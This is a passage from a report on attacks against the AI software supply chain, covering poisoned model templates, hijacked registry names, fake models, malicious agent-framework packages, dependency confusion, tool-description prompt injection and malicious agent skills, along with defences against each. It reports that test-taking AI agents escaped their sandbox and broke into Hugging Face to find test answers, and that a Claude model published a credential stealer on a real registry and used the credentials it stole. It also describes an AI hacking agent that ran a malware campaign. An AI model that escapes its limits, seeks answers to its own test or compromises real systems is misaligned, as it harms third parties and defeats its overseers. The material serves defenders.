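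Antivirus engines and pickle scanners gave no alert on the live files, possibly in part because of their size. Hugging Face's virus scan covers only files under 2 GB, according to KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026), and one of Mir2k's models had nine billion weights, which take up about 4.5 GB even at four bits each.

### A program first, its trigger days later

When Mir2k uploaded the two models, their templates were clean. The account replaced both templates on 26 November, and replaced them again about nine hours later with a version that searched more of the user's files for the model. The attacker hasn't explained the delay, but it had a fairly clear advantage, because for the first few days anyone who read the template or tried the model would have found nothing wrong, while the growing download count made the repository look established.

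If the support company's team had compared one of these models' templates with the original developer's on 24 November, the model would have passed. A pipeline that fetched the newest version at each build would then have received the poisoned template two days later under the old approval. Pinning the commit would have kept the clean template, but the trojan would still have been on the company's disks. Checking the file's length would have caught the trojan on the first day.

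KIberblick recommends checking every new version. It also warns that people who downloaded Mir2k's models before 26 November have the trojan without the trigger, so they may see normal answers and conclude that their copy is safe.

### Downloads, victims and unseen copies

Düzgün refers to more than 2,400 victims in the report's title but notes in the text that Hugging Face counts downloads, not people. One person or pipeline can download a model many times. Some downloads predate the trigger, and later ones did harm only if someone ran the command or an agent followed the instruction. Nobody knows how many machines the attackers infected.

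The figure of 2,428 covers one registry up to one date, so Faisal goes too far in treating it as an upper limit on the number of people affected. Faisal's own article mentions a later count of 2,807. KIberblick found on 29 November that Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories, but Ollama's public library still offered a copy of the timdedid model, with 173 downloads and the same hash as the malicious file. Copies in companies' internal registries don't appear in any public count.

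The count of five malicious models is likewise a minimum. The scan covered public repositories on a single day, so it excluded private repositories, models their owners had already deleted, and any later changes to templates. Its rules might also have missed a sufficiently disguised template.

### Comparing templates and rebuilding files

Fogel and colleagues released a tool that extracts the templates from two GGUF files, compares their hashes and lists any lines that differ. A pipeline can run it before loading a model and stop if the downloaded template doesn't match the original publisher's. The comparison has to use the template inside the downloaded file because, as Pillar Security warns, an attacker can make a repository's page display a clean template while the download contains a different one.

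Many differences are innocent. Organisations add their own system messages, and converters adapt templates to particular runtimes. Hodgkinson found explanations of this kind for the mismatches in the January survey. Fogel and colleagues think false alarms would make the comparison impractical at scale, but a team that uses a dozen models could probably read a dozen short lists of differences. Even a registry might manage, since the 1.8 million files Fogel and colleagues counted contained only 3,130 distinct templates, and a reviewer could approve each template once by its hash.

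A simpler defence is to ignore the embedded template. ThreatRoundup recommends giving the runtime a reviewed template from a separate file, so that later changes to the embedded one have no effect. The team then has to keep its template suited to the model, because incorrect formatting makes answers worse.

Düzgün's tool gguf-radar can remove bytes after the last tensor by building a new file with the same weights. It doesn't need to recognise what it removes, so it also removes compressed programs. Düzgün identified four places in a GGUF file where an attacker can hide data, two of which the real attacks used, and the tool cleans all four. The new file keeps any backdoor in the weights. It would also keep malware stored in the weights' least significant bits, a technique researchers demonstrated in 2021.

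Rebuilding also gives the file a new hash, so the team has to record which original it came from. KIberblick hadn't tested gguf-radar, which was two days old at the time, and advised readers to review its code and run it in isolation.

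## How registries deliver a malicious model

A pipeline usually requests a model by name, and the registry resolves that name to specific files. If an attacker can change which files the name resolves to, the same line of Python that fetched a good model last month will fetch the attacker's model today, even though nobody at the support company has edited anything.

### From a name to a file

Suppose the support company uses a model named `northlake/reply-8b`, where `northlake` is the account that published it and `reply-8b` is the repository. Each model on Hugging Face has its own repository in Git, the system most programmers use to track changes to code. Each time the publisher saves a change, Git records a snapshot of all the files, called a commit. A branch is a label that moves to each new commit the publisher adds to it. If the pipeline gives only the model's name, Hugging Face looks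 up the account, then the repository, then whichever commit the main branch marks at that moment.

| Part of the request | Example | Who can make it lead to different files |
|---|---|---|
| Account | `northlake` | Anyone, once the owner has deleted the account and freed the name |
| Repository | `reply-8b` | Anyone who can write to the account |
| Branch | `main` | Anyone who can write to the account, with every new commit |
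| Commit | A 40-character hash | In practice, nobody |

Git calculates a commit's hash from the snapshot and the history before it. Weights are too large to keep in Git, so the repository holds a short pointer to each weights file, containing that file's hash. If the publisher changes a single number in the weights, the pointer changes, and so does the commit's hash. A pipeline that requests the commit the team reviewed therefore gets the same files, or an error if they no longer exist.

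The pipeline still relies on Hugging Face to send the files that belong to the commit. A team can check this by hashing the downloaded files and comparing the hashes with its own record. This check also helps if someone breaks into the registry.

### Abandoned account names

An account name can pass to a new owner without the first owner's knowledge. In 2025, *Model Namespace Reuse*, by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described how attackers could exploit this to run code on Microsoft's and Google's AI platforms.

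When a user or organisation deletes its Hugging Face account, anyone can register the old account name. The new owner can then create a repository with the old model's name, and any code that still loads the model by that name will receive the new owner's files. If Northlake deleted its account, the support company would probably notice, because the company's builds would fail until an attacker took over the name.

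A transfer gives no such warning. Suppose a larger company buys Northlake and moves the models to its own account. Hugging Face redirects requests from the old name to the new one so that existing pipelines keep working. The redirect still works after someone deletes the empty `northlake` account. But if an attacker then registers `northlake` and uploads a model called `reply-8b`, Hugging Face stops redirecting and serves the attacker's copy, and the support company's builds still succeed.

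Unit 42 tried this on Google's Vertex AI, a service for building and running models. Its catalogue let customers deploy many Hugging Face models in a few steps and showed a green tick beside those Google had verified for deployment. Several of the ticked models came from accounts that no longer existed. The researchers registered the name of one of these accounts and uploaded a model that opened a reverse shell, a connection through which an outsider can type commands on the machine. When Vertex AI deployed the model, they gained access to the container running it, but only limited access to the rest of Google's cloud. The same method worked on Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, where they obtained the permissions of the machine serving the model. They removed the malicious code after each demonstration.

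Unit 42 also searched GitHub and found thousands of projects, some well known, that refer to models whose account names anyone could claim. The number of running systems at risk is harder to estimate because many projects on GitHub are no longer used. The references appeared in default settings, example notebooks and documentation, as well as in the lines that load a model, so a team that searches only its loading code could miss some.

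After Unit 42 reported the problem in February 2025, Google began scanning its catalogue daily for models whose author accounts no longer existed, and it blocks their deployment. This should catch most abandoned names before anyone exploits them. If the scan only checks whether the account exists, it may miss a name that an attacker registers between scans. Unit 42 considered the underlying problem unsolved for anyone who fetches models by name alone.

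Pinning the commit is a better defence. An attacker who takes over the name can't produce different files with the old hash, so the build would stop with an error. A pipeline can also look for warning signs in advance by checking whether Hugging Face redirects any of its model names and whether the original accounts still exist.

### Lookalike models

To exploit an abandoned name, an attacker must find one that people still use. It is easier to invent a name that resembles a popular one and wait for someone to choose it by mistake. The most often quoted count of such lookalikes on Hugging Face is 1,574, which researchers in China reached in 2025 by comparing 1,020,755 models with the 100 most downloaded ones. They found suspicious or harmful characteristics in 10.4% of the lookalikes, or about 160 models. Most of the 1,574 therefore showed no sign of malice beyond their resemblance to a popular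 model.

The same researchers compared the names of 127,011 organisations and found 302 that fitted the pattern, of which about 15 (4.8%) showed explicit malicious intent. Their figures for models could be too low as well as too high, because they counted only imitations of the 100 most popular models, and Hugging Face now hosts more than three times as many public models, by Düzgün's count.

The usual way to compare names is edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one name into another. According to *typosquatting in package managers* (2025), 18 of 40 past lookalike packages were within two edits of the genuine name, so a check limited to two edits would have missed more than half of them. Raising the limit catches more lookalikes but also flags more legitimate names.

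Lookalike names are harder to detect among models than among packages because model names describe the model. Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.2-3B differ by one character, and both are genuine models from Meta. Volunteers who retrain or convert a model normally keep most of its name so people can tell where it came from. *I see models being a whole other thing* (2023), a study of how developers name models, concludes that methods designed for packages will catch some lookalike models but miss others. It suggests that registries could instead check whether a model's name matches its architecture. This check would not detect a backdoor in a real Llama model.

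Attackers can also imitate an account while keeping the model's name unchanged. *TypoSmart* (2025), which describes a system for detecting lookalikes across several registries, gives the example `qooqle-bert/bert-base-uncased`, with two letters changed in the name of Google's account. Protect AI's *Unveiling AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* warned of organisations on Hugging Face that imitated known companies. *Practicalities of Malicious Models* (2024), by a security tester who had used such accounts in authorised attacks, says malicious models are practical mainly because of how organisations work on Hugging Face. The tester worried more about an interface that leads engineers to trust harmful files than about such files sitting unnoticed in a huge registry.

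On 7 May 2026, HiddenLayer identified `Open-OSS/privacy-filter`, one of the year's most visible fakes, as malicious. The repository imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter, copied its description almost word for word, and delivered information-stealing malware. A simple account-name check would have missed it because "Open-OSS" is four edits away from "openai", yet the name looks plausible to someone who knows that OpenAI has released open-source models.

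The repository's apparent popularity made it look even more plausible. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious Hugging Face Repository Typosquats OpenAI* reports that it had over 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in less than 18 hours, and was among the top trending repositories. HiddenLayer thought someone had almost certainly inflated both numbers. Once a script has downloaded a fake repository enough times, the repository appears in popularity rankings, where real users find it and add to the total by downloading it.

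This also weakens automatic checks based on popularity. *Typosquatting in package managers* describes SpellBound, a 2020 tool that looks for packages that resemble popular ones but have suspicious usage patterns. It wrongly flagged only 0.5% of packages, but at that rate, a scan of all 3.27 million models on Hugging Face would produce around 16,000 false alarms. An attacker who can simulate normal usage might still get through. A team with a dozen models has a much easier task because it can find each publisher's account through the publisher's own website and record it once.

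### The fake Qwen2 models

Qwen2 is Alibaba's family of open-weight models. At the end of October 2026, Antipov (2026) reported that Pluto Security had found many fake Qwen2 models on Hugging Face (*Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену*, roughly "They wanted to run Qwen2 and ran a crypto farm"). The fakes mined cryptocurrency on the machines of people who tried to run them, and one of the most popular contained no neural network.

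*Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026) describes a similar fake from March. The repository, `LQCTestingSpace/lqc_model`, was presented as a Qwen2 model but held only a 10.2-kilobyte pickle file, which opened a reverse shell to a rented server in Singapore. It had been online for three days and had 108 downloads. Each of Hugging Face's scanners had either reported "No issue" or not yet finished. The repository may have been an experiment, given the account's name, but the shell would still have given whoever controlled it access to any machine that loaded the file.

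Comparing names would not have connected `lqc_model` with Qwen2. Its size was a much better clue, since the smallest Qwen2 model has about half a billion weights and takes up hundreds of megabytes. A pipeline could catch fakes this crude by checking that a repository contains weight files of roughly the expected size before it loads anything. An attacker can get past that check by including a copy of the real weights, though this makes the upload larger.

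### A campaign run by an AI agent

On 24 November 2026, a new account on Hugging Face published a model called `llama-3.2-1b-tuned`. JFrog, a company that sells software for storing and checking packages, concluded with high confidence that the publisher was ARTEX, an AI hacking agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Nobody has identified the person who directed it.

If a user allowed the repository's Python code to run, it stole passwords and keys from environment variables, along with any token for controlling a Kubernetes cluster (a group of machines that run containers). It then saved them as a new file in the attacker's Hugging Face repository. Many companies let their model-loading machines contact Hugging Face and little else, so this traffic could pass through a firewall that would have blocked traffic to an unfamiliar server. ThreatRoundup recommends letting these machines download from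 Hugging Face but blocking requests that write to it. Few machines that only load models should need to write there.

Fourteen seconds after the upload, the agent tested the model on its own machine, which became the first one compromised. The code published the agent's OpenAI key, database password and task list, which let JFrog's researchers see that the same machine was also running a phishing server.

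Five hours later the same account, now renamed, uploaded `mistral-7b-utterance`. This model had no weights, and Hugging Face showed no warning about it. The first model had included two malicious pickle files, which a pickle scanner can recognise, but the second model's malicious code was in ordinary Python files. The code also searched for the folders and databases of what seems to have been one particular model-serving system. A team that blocked the first account by name would have missed the second model, although the account's internal ID number stayed the same.

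Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day. Only two were the fake models. Nine were tests of how a library loads tokenizers, and the names of the other two, `loot` and `lootrepo`, suggest storage for stolen data. JFrog found no data from real victims. The campaign matters more for its speed than its size, since within an afternoon the agent went from a failed test to a model that drew no warning.

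### Stolen accounts and the July 2026 intrusion

Instead of using a fake name, an attacker may have a real publisher's access token, which programs use in place of a password. If the token permits writing, the attacker can add a commit to the publisher's model, and every pipeline that follows the main branch will fetch it. The model still has its genuine download count and the publisher's reputation. Pinning also protects existing users from this attack, because the malicious files are in a new commit.

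Such tokens can be easy to find. On 10 July 2026 an OpenAI agent found 14 users' credentials in a public dataset on Hugging Face and confirmed that they allowed writing to the platform. OpenAI's August report on the incident describes what that agent and many others did next.

The agents were taking a test of how well they could exploit software flaws. They had no direct internet access but could install packages through Artifactory, JFrog's software for fetching packages from public registries and keeping copies. Starting on 8 July, agents used a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet. According to OpenAI (2026), these agents inferred that Hugging Face might hold the solutions to the test and set out to get them.

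Between 11 and 13 July, the agents broke into part of Hugging Face's production systems. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) describes two initial ways in, both using malicious datasets. The datasets first made a data-processing server reveal its own files, including credentials, and later ran commands on such servers. By OpenAI's count, the agents ran code on 41 of these servers and took full control of at least one production machine. They also obtained production credentials and some internal data, downloaded four private code repositories, and gained the equivalent of administrator access to one Kubernetes cluster. HiddenLayer later found that the agents had stored their tools and stolen data in public Hugging Face repositories.

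Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, says the company found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces (small hosted applications). It makes a stronger claim about the company's container images and published packages, saying they had been verified as clean. The difference matters because the company was still investigating and didn't yet know whose agents had attacked it. OpenAI itself didn't notice suspicious activity until 19 July.

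OpenAI's later report makes tampering seem less likely. It says the agents were looking for test answers, so they had little reason to alter anyone's model, and its list of what they reached includes no altered models. A team that recorded the hashes of its model files before July could check whether those files had changed by downloading them again and comparing hashes, but teams without such records have to rely on the two companies.

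Unit 42 recommends that teams copy important models to their own registry, which protects them from renamed accounts and new commits on Hugging Face. They also have to patch and monitor that registry like any other server, because OpenAI's agents escaped through the same kind of internal service in this incident.

### Scans, badges and takedowns

HiddenLayer notes that Hugging Face runs its own scanners and also sends uploaded files to VirusTotal, which checks them with many antivirus programs. The March fake shows that users can download a model before these scans finish, so a pipeline that reads the results should treat a pending scan as a failure and wait. The second ARTEX model showed that a clean result is weaker evidence of safety than it appears.

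Hugging Face gives some organisations a verified badge, which can help users recognise real publishers and makes large companies harder to impersonate, though many honest volunteers have no badge. The badge applies to the account, so it would remain if someone stole a token and uploaded a malicious commit. Similarly, Google's green tick stayed beside models after their publishers had disappeared.

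Hugging Face seems to act quickly once someone reports a malicious model. It disabled the ARTEX repositories on the day they appeared. Düzgün published the scan results for the five malicious GGUF models on 27 November, and KIberblick found the models disabled two days later. They had been online for at most five to eight days, and most of that time passed before anyone noticed the attack.

Takedowns under the hub's content policy have been less thorough. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports that Hugging Face removed one model marketed for cyberattacks but left many others. In July it hosted more than 6,500 models with labels such as "uncensored", which means that someone had removed their safety training. The malicious GGUF models had the same label, but so many other models use it that it is of little use for detecting malware.

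Disabling a repository does not remove copies elsewhere, such as the GGUF model that stayed on Ollama. Registries could look for such copies automatically by comparing file hashes, but this finds only identical files, and converting or quantizing a malicious model changes its hash.

Cloud catalogues can pass a malicious model from Hugging Face to customers who never visit the site. Kaggle, Google's site for data scientists, offers thousands of models that originated on Hugging Face, and Unit 42 found several whose account names an attacker could claim. The support company's own registry will also keep serving a model after Hugging Face has removed the original, so the team needs a record of each model's source account, commit and file hashes to search when a warning appears.

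## Malicious packages, agent frameworks and agent skills

The support company's agent framework is a Python package. An attacker who hides code in a model file has to find a loader that will execute it, but the team installs a package in order to run its code. A malicious version does harm as soon as Python executes it on the runner.

### When a package's code runs

Some packages run code during installation. PyPI offers wheels, which pip only unpacks, and source distributions, which pip may have to build on the user's machine by running a script from the publisher. A team can tell pip to accept only wheels, which prevents installation scripts from running but also excludes any package that exists only as source.

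Code can also run on import, when a program loads the package to use it. *Anthropic Incident* (Sharma, 2026) describes both as the normal way packaging works, not a bug. Malicious code that runs only on import does nothing until a program imports the package.

A less familiar Python feature runs code every time the interpreter starts. At startup, Python reads every `.pth` file in `site-packages`, the folder where it keeps installed packages. These files mostly list extra folders to search for modules, but if a line begins with the word `import`, Python executes the whole line as code. According to Python's *site* documentation, such lines run whether or not the program ever uses the module they name.

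Checking whether an application calls a suspect package will not catch a startup hook of this kind. Reviewers often make this check, which is sensible for an ordinary bug because a faulty function rarely does harm if nobody calls it. But any Python program in the same environment runs the code in a `.pth` file when it starts, including the test runner, a developer's editor and pip itself. This happens even if nothing in the application mentions the package, which pip may have installed because another package required it.

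Python's developers have begun to restrict how `.pth` files run code at startup. *PEP 829* (Warsaw, 2026) proposed moving startup code into separate `.start` files, which can only name a function inside an installed module. Python's developers accepted the proposal in April 2026 for Python 3.15, according to the Python Developer Tooling Handbook's *What is PEP 829?* Version 3.15 still runs the old import lines, but 3.18 will ignore them. Startup code will then be easier to find, because the file names alone will show where it is. Warsaw acknowledges that a malicious package can still run code this way. In the Agent Framework attack, the `.pth` file had a single line that imported a module, and a `.start` file could have launched the same malware.

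### The Agent Framework releases

Microsoft Agent Framework is an open-source toolkit for building agents. Its main PyPI package, `agent-framework`, is a meta-package that mostly installs the packages containing the framework's code. On 17 November 2026 at 20:35 UTC, someone uploaded a malicious version, 1.26.1, and 33 minutes later a second one, 1.26.2. Aikido's *Two malicious agent-framework releases hit PyPI in 33 minutes* puts the total exposure time at about 45 minutes.

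Both were injected releases. *Microsoft agent-framework Compromised* (Read, 2026) lists signs that version 1.26.1 came from outside Microsoft's normal release process. The project's repository had no matching release, and its main branch didn't contain the malicious code. Microsoft normally publishes a wheel and a source distribution, along with a core package of the same version number, but 1.26.1 was published only as a wheel and depended on core version 1.26.0. Because that core package was genuine, applications kept working normally.

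A rule that accepts only wheels would have let 1.26.1 through. pip ran nothing from the package while unpacking it, but it left a `.pth` file in `site-packages`, and the next time Python started, the file launched a credential stealer in the background. According to Read, the stealer collected:

- environment variables whose names contained strings such as TOKEN, SECRET, OPENAI or HF_, along with similar values from up to 300 other running processes;
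- up to 60 credential files, including those for Azure, Git, Docker, npm (the main registry for JavaScript packages) and Hugging Face;
- details of the Azure machine it was running on;
- new identity tokens, which it requested from Azure and from Azure DevOps, Microsoft's own CI/CD service.

It sent everything in one request to webhook.site, a public service that developers use to inspect web traffic.

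Version 1.26.2 put the stealer in files with different names, so a defender who searched only for the names from 1.26.1 would have missed it. It also requested identity tokens from GitHub Actions, GitHub's CI/CD service. Suppose the support company builds its agent on Agent Framework and lists the package without pinning a version. In a build at 20:50, the malware would have stolen the build's environment variables and Hugging Face token. In a build at 21:10, it could also have stolen a GitHub token that gives access to the company's Azure account, if the workflow had permission to request one. If the team had pinned 1.26.0, neither build would have installed the malware.

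A build during those 45 minutes could also have carried the hook into production. The runner installs packages into the container image, so the image would have included the `.pth` file. Once the reviewer approved the image, the same stealer would have started inside the production cluster.

### Tokens that rotation does not cover

After a theft like this, the usual advice is to rotate secrets, which means replacing every password and key the malware could have read. The security company SafeDep warns that rotating stored secrets doesn't cover tokens the malware requested itself, as quoted in The Hacker News' *Attackers Compromise Microsoft's Agent Framework PyPI Package to Steal Cloud Credentials* (2026).

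Many pipelines no longer store a cloud password. Instead, the job requests a signed statement of its identity, called an OIDC token, from GitHub or Azure DevOps, and Azure exchanges it for temporary access. An Azure virtual machine can likewise have a managed identity, and programs on the machine can request tokens for it. These tokens are usually safer than a stored password because there is nothing permanent to steal, but malware inside the job can make the same requests. The stealer requested managed-identity tokens for 12 Azure services, including the one that stores a company's other keys.

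If the support company replaces all its stored keys the next morning, the attacker's copies of the old keys stop working, but a temporary token remains valid until it expires. By then the attacker may have used it to read more secrets or create a new login that lasts much longer. The team therefore also has to search Azure's logs for anything the pipeline's identity did after the infected build, and undo it.

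It isn't clear whether the attacker obtained any such tokens. KBY Technologies' *Microsoft agent-framework PyPI Package Hijacked* (2026) reports JFrog's finding that the request to Azure DevOps was malformed and would have failed. StepSecurity, another security company, had not confirmed that any request succeeded. But JFrog's finding doesn't cover the requests for managed-identity tokens, and a team that can't see its own logs should probably assume that those requests succeeded.

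According to KBY Technologies, JFrog also warns that running `pip uninstall` triggers the hook again, because pip is a Python program and so starts Python. Rebuilding the environment from a clean image avoids this.

### How many systems the attacker reached

Aikido puts the package at about 190,000 downloads a month, which averages around 200 in 45 minutes, some of them by mirrors and scanners. Read confirmed that the attacker's inbox captured at most 50 requests. A machine that started Python several times could have sent several requests, so the attacker probably received data from fewer than 50 machines. Even one request could contain the credentials for a company's whole deployment.

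Nobody has publicly explained how the attacker gained publishing access, but the second upload shows that the attacker still had it 33 minutes after the first. Earlier in the year, an attacker had stolen the PyPI token for another Microsoft package, durabletask, but Read found no link between the two incidents. PyPI's own hash would have matched the malicious file. Similarly, Snyk reported that a malicious LiteLLM release earlier in 2026 passed every standard integrity check because the attacker had published it with legitimate credentials.

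### The mistralai and MemTensor releases

The AI company Mistral publishes a Python package, `mistralai`, for calling its models. A malicious version, 2.4.6, was on PyPI for about three hours early on 12 May 2026. The malicious code ran only on Linux, when a program imported the package. It downloaded a second program, `transformers.pyz`, and started it in the background. Tom's Hardware suggests that the attacker chose this name to resemble Hugging Face's Transformers library, which would attract little notice on a machine that runs models. Microsoft found that the second program mainly stole credentials, but could also delete files on machines in certain countries.

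Mistral (2026) traced the release to an affected developer device and a worm (a self-spreading program) that came from the compromise of an unrelated package, TanStack. GitLab's *GHSA-wx9m-wx4f-4cmg* (2026) adds that the upload bypassed the project's normal pipeline, which used Trusted Publishing. With Trusted Publishing, PyPI accepts releases from a project's build workflow without a stored password. PyPI evidently still accepted uploads to the project by another route, so the safer method gave less protection than it appeared to.

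This release did not put LiteLLM's users at risk. LiteLLM's *Security Update* explains that its code calls Mistral's service directly over the web and neither installs nor imports `mistralai`. Not importing a package is enough to avoid an attack that runs on import, but the attack in the Agent Framework releases could be avoided only by not installing them.

MemTensor makes software that gives agents a long-term memory. In September 2026 attackers published malicious versions of two of its packages, according to The Hacker News' *Compromised MemTensor Packages Deliver sckit Credential Stealer via npm and PyPI* (2026). The Python package ran its malware on import. The JavaScript package, a plugin for the agent program OpenClaw, ran its malware when the agent's gateway started. Each time the agent looked something up in memory, the plugin ran the malware again and passed it the user's prompt.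 In a support system, that prompt could include a customer's message.

| Package | Malicious versions | When the code ran | How the attacker could publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| `agent-framework`, PyPI, November 2026 | 1.26.1 and 1.26.2 | Every Python start | Unknown |
| `mistralai`, PyPI, May 2026 | 2.4.6 | Import, on Linux | Traced to an affected developer device |
| `MemoryOS`, PyPI, September 2026 | 2.0.34 | Import | A token taken from MemTensor's release pipeline |
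| `@memtensor/memos-cloud-openclaw-plugin`, npm, September 2026 | 0.1.21, 0.1.23 and 0.1.25 | Gateway start and each memory lookup | A token taken from MemTensor's release pipeline |

Versions 0.1.22 and 0.1.24 of the plugin were clean. A team that tested one of these and then allowed automatic updates would have received the malware with the next release. The Hacker News advised going back to 0.1.20, the last version before the attack.

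### Why attackers choose agent frameworks

An agent acts on other systems, so the process that runs it tends to hold many credentials. The support company's agent needs one for its ticket system and perhaps others for a hosted model, a customer database and outgoing email. An attacker who compromises an agent framework can therefore be fairly sure of finding valuable credentials, which is less certain with a library that resizes images.

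The keys are often long-lived too. Okta, an identity software vendor, says developers repeatedly connect agents directly to production systems with static tokens, often without any formal security programme. Anyone who copies such a token from a configuration file can use it. StepSecurity similarly noted that the MemTensor plugin runs inside a process that handles users' text and may inherit the credentials of whoever started it.

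Agent frameworks are also installed as dependencies, on systems whose owners never chose them. A developer installs a tool that requires an agent framework, which in turn requires a package for calling models. If the tool's author wrote a loose requirement such as `agent-framework>=1.26`, pip could have installed the malicious release along with the tool.

Some attacks on AI packages don't target AI specifically. The worm that reached `mistralai` also published malicious versions of more than 170 npm packages, and it got to Mistral through a web-development package. The Agent Framework stealer seems to have targeted AI more deliberately, since it searched for OpenAI and Hugging Face keys by name and concentrated on Azure, where many of Microsoft's customers run their agents.

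Attackers can also use stolen credentials to compromise more packages. SANS Internet Storm Center reports that attackers used credentials stolen through TanStack on 11 May to publish a malicious code editor extension a week later, and that the extension gave them a way into GitHub itself.

### Dependency confusion

An attacker without a stolen account can use dependency confusion, which exploits the way pip chooses between registries. Suppose the support company keeps its own package, `desk-tools`, in an internal registry and has configured pip to search both that registry and PyPI. pip gathers the versions from both and normally installs the highest, giving the internal registry no priority. If the attacker registers `desk-tools` on PyPI as version 99, the company's next unpinned build will install the attacker's package.

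The security researcher Alex Birsan demonstrated dependency confusion in 2021 by collecting the names of internal packages from public code and registering them on public registries. His harmless test code ran inside more than 35 companies, including Apple and Microsoft. In December 2022, a real case affected PyTorch, whose test builds depended on a package called `torchtriton` in PyTorch's own registry. Someone registered the same name on PyPI, and for five days, people who installed the Linux test builds with pip received a package that stole files such as their login keys. PyTorch renamed the dependency and reserved the new name on PyPI.

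OSV's *MAL-2026-2725* (2026) records a malicious npm package called `agent-framework-web`, version 9.9.9. The attacker may have chosen such a high version number to outrank a private package of the same name, but the entry doesn't give the purpose.

A team can prevent dependency confusion by pointing pip at one internal registry and limiting which package names that registry can fetch from outside. Hash pinning also prevents it.

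### Lookalikes and invented names

Lookalike packages work much like lookalike models, and the more convincing ones use plausible names rather than misspellings. Strobes' *MAL-2026-2831* (2026) classifies the malicious PyPI package `azure-ai-agentserver-githubcopilot` as a lookalike. Its name combines real product names in the style of Microsoft's own packages, so a developer could easily mistake it for an official Azure package.

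Attackers can also get plausible names for malicious packages from coding models, which sometimes import packages that have never existed. If an attacker registers one of these names, anyone who follows the model's instructions will install the attacker's code.

In *We Have a Package for You!* (2025), Spracklen and colleagues measured how often language models invent package names when writing code. They had 16 models write 576,000 Python and JavaScript programs and checked every package the programs referenced. Of the 2.23 million references, 19.7% were to packages that didn't exist, and these included 205,474 different invented names. The rate averaged 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones.

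An attacker benefits from registering an invented package name only if models produce it again. The researchers took 500 prompts that had led to an invented name and ran each ten more times. The same name came back all ten times in 43% of cases and never in 39%. An attacker could therefore find names that recur by asking a model the ordinary questions developers ask.

These rates are probably too high for today's models, since the study tested models from 2024 or earlier. *Importing Phantoms* (Krishna et al., 2025) found that models which scored better on a coding test tended to invent fewer packages. Coding agents can also look up a package name before using it, but that check stops working once an attacker registers the name, because the package then exists.

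Bar Lanyado of Lasso Security tested whether people install packages whose names language models have made up. Models often recommended installing `huggingface-cli`, which was the name of a command but not of a package. Lanyado registered it as an empty package, and it received over 30,000 downloads in three months. The installation instructions for one of Alibaba's public research projects included it.

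In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed an attack by an AI model. According to Sharma, a Claude model was taking a cybersecurity test that should have had no connection to the real internet. A setup document named a Python package that didn't exist, so the model wrote a credential-stealing package under that name and published it on PyPI, believing the registry was part of the simulation. Within about an hour, 15 real systems had run the package. One was a security company's malware scanner, which installed packages to examine them, and the model used the stolen credentials to get further into that company's systems.

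The document was part of the test, so the owners of the 15 systems had probably never read it. Most of the systems may have been automated services that fetch new PyPI packages. The incident is therefore weak evidence that developers fall for invented names, but it shows how soon after publication even an unknown package can run somewhere.

### Tool servers

Agents commonly reach outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. An MCP server offers tools such as "send an email" or "look up an order". The agent's software retrieves a list of these tools from the server and gives the model each tool's name and plain-language description, so that the model can choose among them.

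Attackers can hide instructions to the model in a tool's description. In April 2025 the security company Invariant Labs demonstrated this with a tool that was presented as a way to add two numbers. Its description also instructed the model to read a private key file and include the contents when calling the tool. Users normally saw only a short summary, so they could approve the call without seeing that instruction. The malicious tool doesn't have to run, because the model has already read its description, which can change how the model uses a different, legitimate server. A server can also provide a harmless description during the team's review and a malicious one later.

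Tool servers contain ordinary code as well, and a malicious change there can be very small. In September 2025 Koi Security reported that `postmark-mcp`, an unofficial npm package for sending email through the Postmark service, had begun sending a hidden copy of every message to an outside address. Its publisher had released 15 clean versions before adding the extra recipient with a single line of code. A scanner that looks for dangerous functions would find little to flag, because the package was meant to send email.

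Even a legitimate server can return malicious text, because other people write the emails and web pages it retrieves. In May 2026, Microsoft (2026) warned Agent Framework users that most agents in production relied on a defensive prompt or a homemade allowlist, and that both fail silently when someone puts an instruction into an email or a tool's result. Microsoft added a feature meant to enforce limits more reliably. That feature could not have stopped the malicious releases six months later, because they ran as code before any model received a prompt.

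### Malicious skills on ClawHub

ClawHub is a public marketplace of skills for OpenClaw. In early February 2026, Koi Security published an audit of all 2,857 skills it had found there and judged 341 of them malicious. It attributed 335 of those to one campaign, which it named ClawHavoc.

Many of these skills looked professional and posed as useful tools, such as cryptocurrency wallet trackers. Their instructions required the user to install other software first and included a link or a command to copy. On a Mac, this step installed Atomic Stealer, which steals passwords and wallets. An agent with permission to run commands could follow such instructions without asking anyone.

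Later that month the Chinese security company Antiy reported 1,184 malicious skills. Antiy counted malicious skills from the marketplace's whole history, including ones ClawHub had already removed, whereas Koi examined only the skills on offer at one time. ClawHub was also growing very quickly. When Koi repeated its audit in mid-February, it found 824 malicious skills among more than 10,700.

The share of skills that were malicious fell from 12% in Koi's first audit to less than 8% in its second, even though their number more than doubled. Antiy's figure can't be turned into a share in the same way because it includes skills that were no longer available. None of the totals measures how many people installed a malicious skill or lost anything.

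Counts of malicious skills also greatly overstate the number of attackers. Antiy traced the 1,184 malicious skills it counted to 12 accounts, one of which had uploaded 677. It is therefore useful for the support company to check who published a skill. If one skill from an account is found to be malicious, the team should remove everything else from that account without waiting to examine each skill.

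## Attacks on build pipelines and their security scanners

An attacker usually needs the credentials of someone allowed to release a genuine package to publish a malicious version of it, and build pipelines are a good place to find them. MemTensor's attackers took a publishing token from its release pipeline. Attackers took control of the releases of LiteLLM, the package for calling many models, twice in 2026, both times through a pipeline. In March, the attackers got in through a security scanner that LiteLLM's pipeline ran on its own code.

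### Why attackers want the runner

The support company's runner executes third-party code while it holds credentials for registries and cloud services. A developer's laptop holds similar credentials, but in some ways a runner suits an attacker better. It installs the newest release of any unpinned dependency many times a day, unattended. GitHub deletes its hosted runners after each job, which also removes most traces of the malware.

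Some of the stolen credentials also keep working after the job ends. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) warns that a PyPI API token works until someone revokes it, so an attacker can use it much later even if nobody noticed the original theft. Attackers keep using stolen tokens to inject malware into more packages as long as this gets them new credentials.

### Version tags, outside triggers and broad tokens

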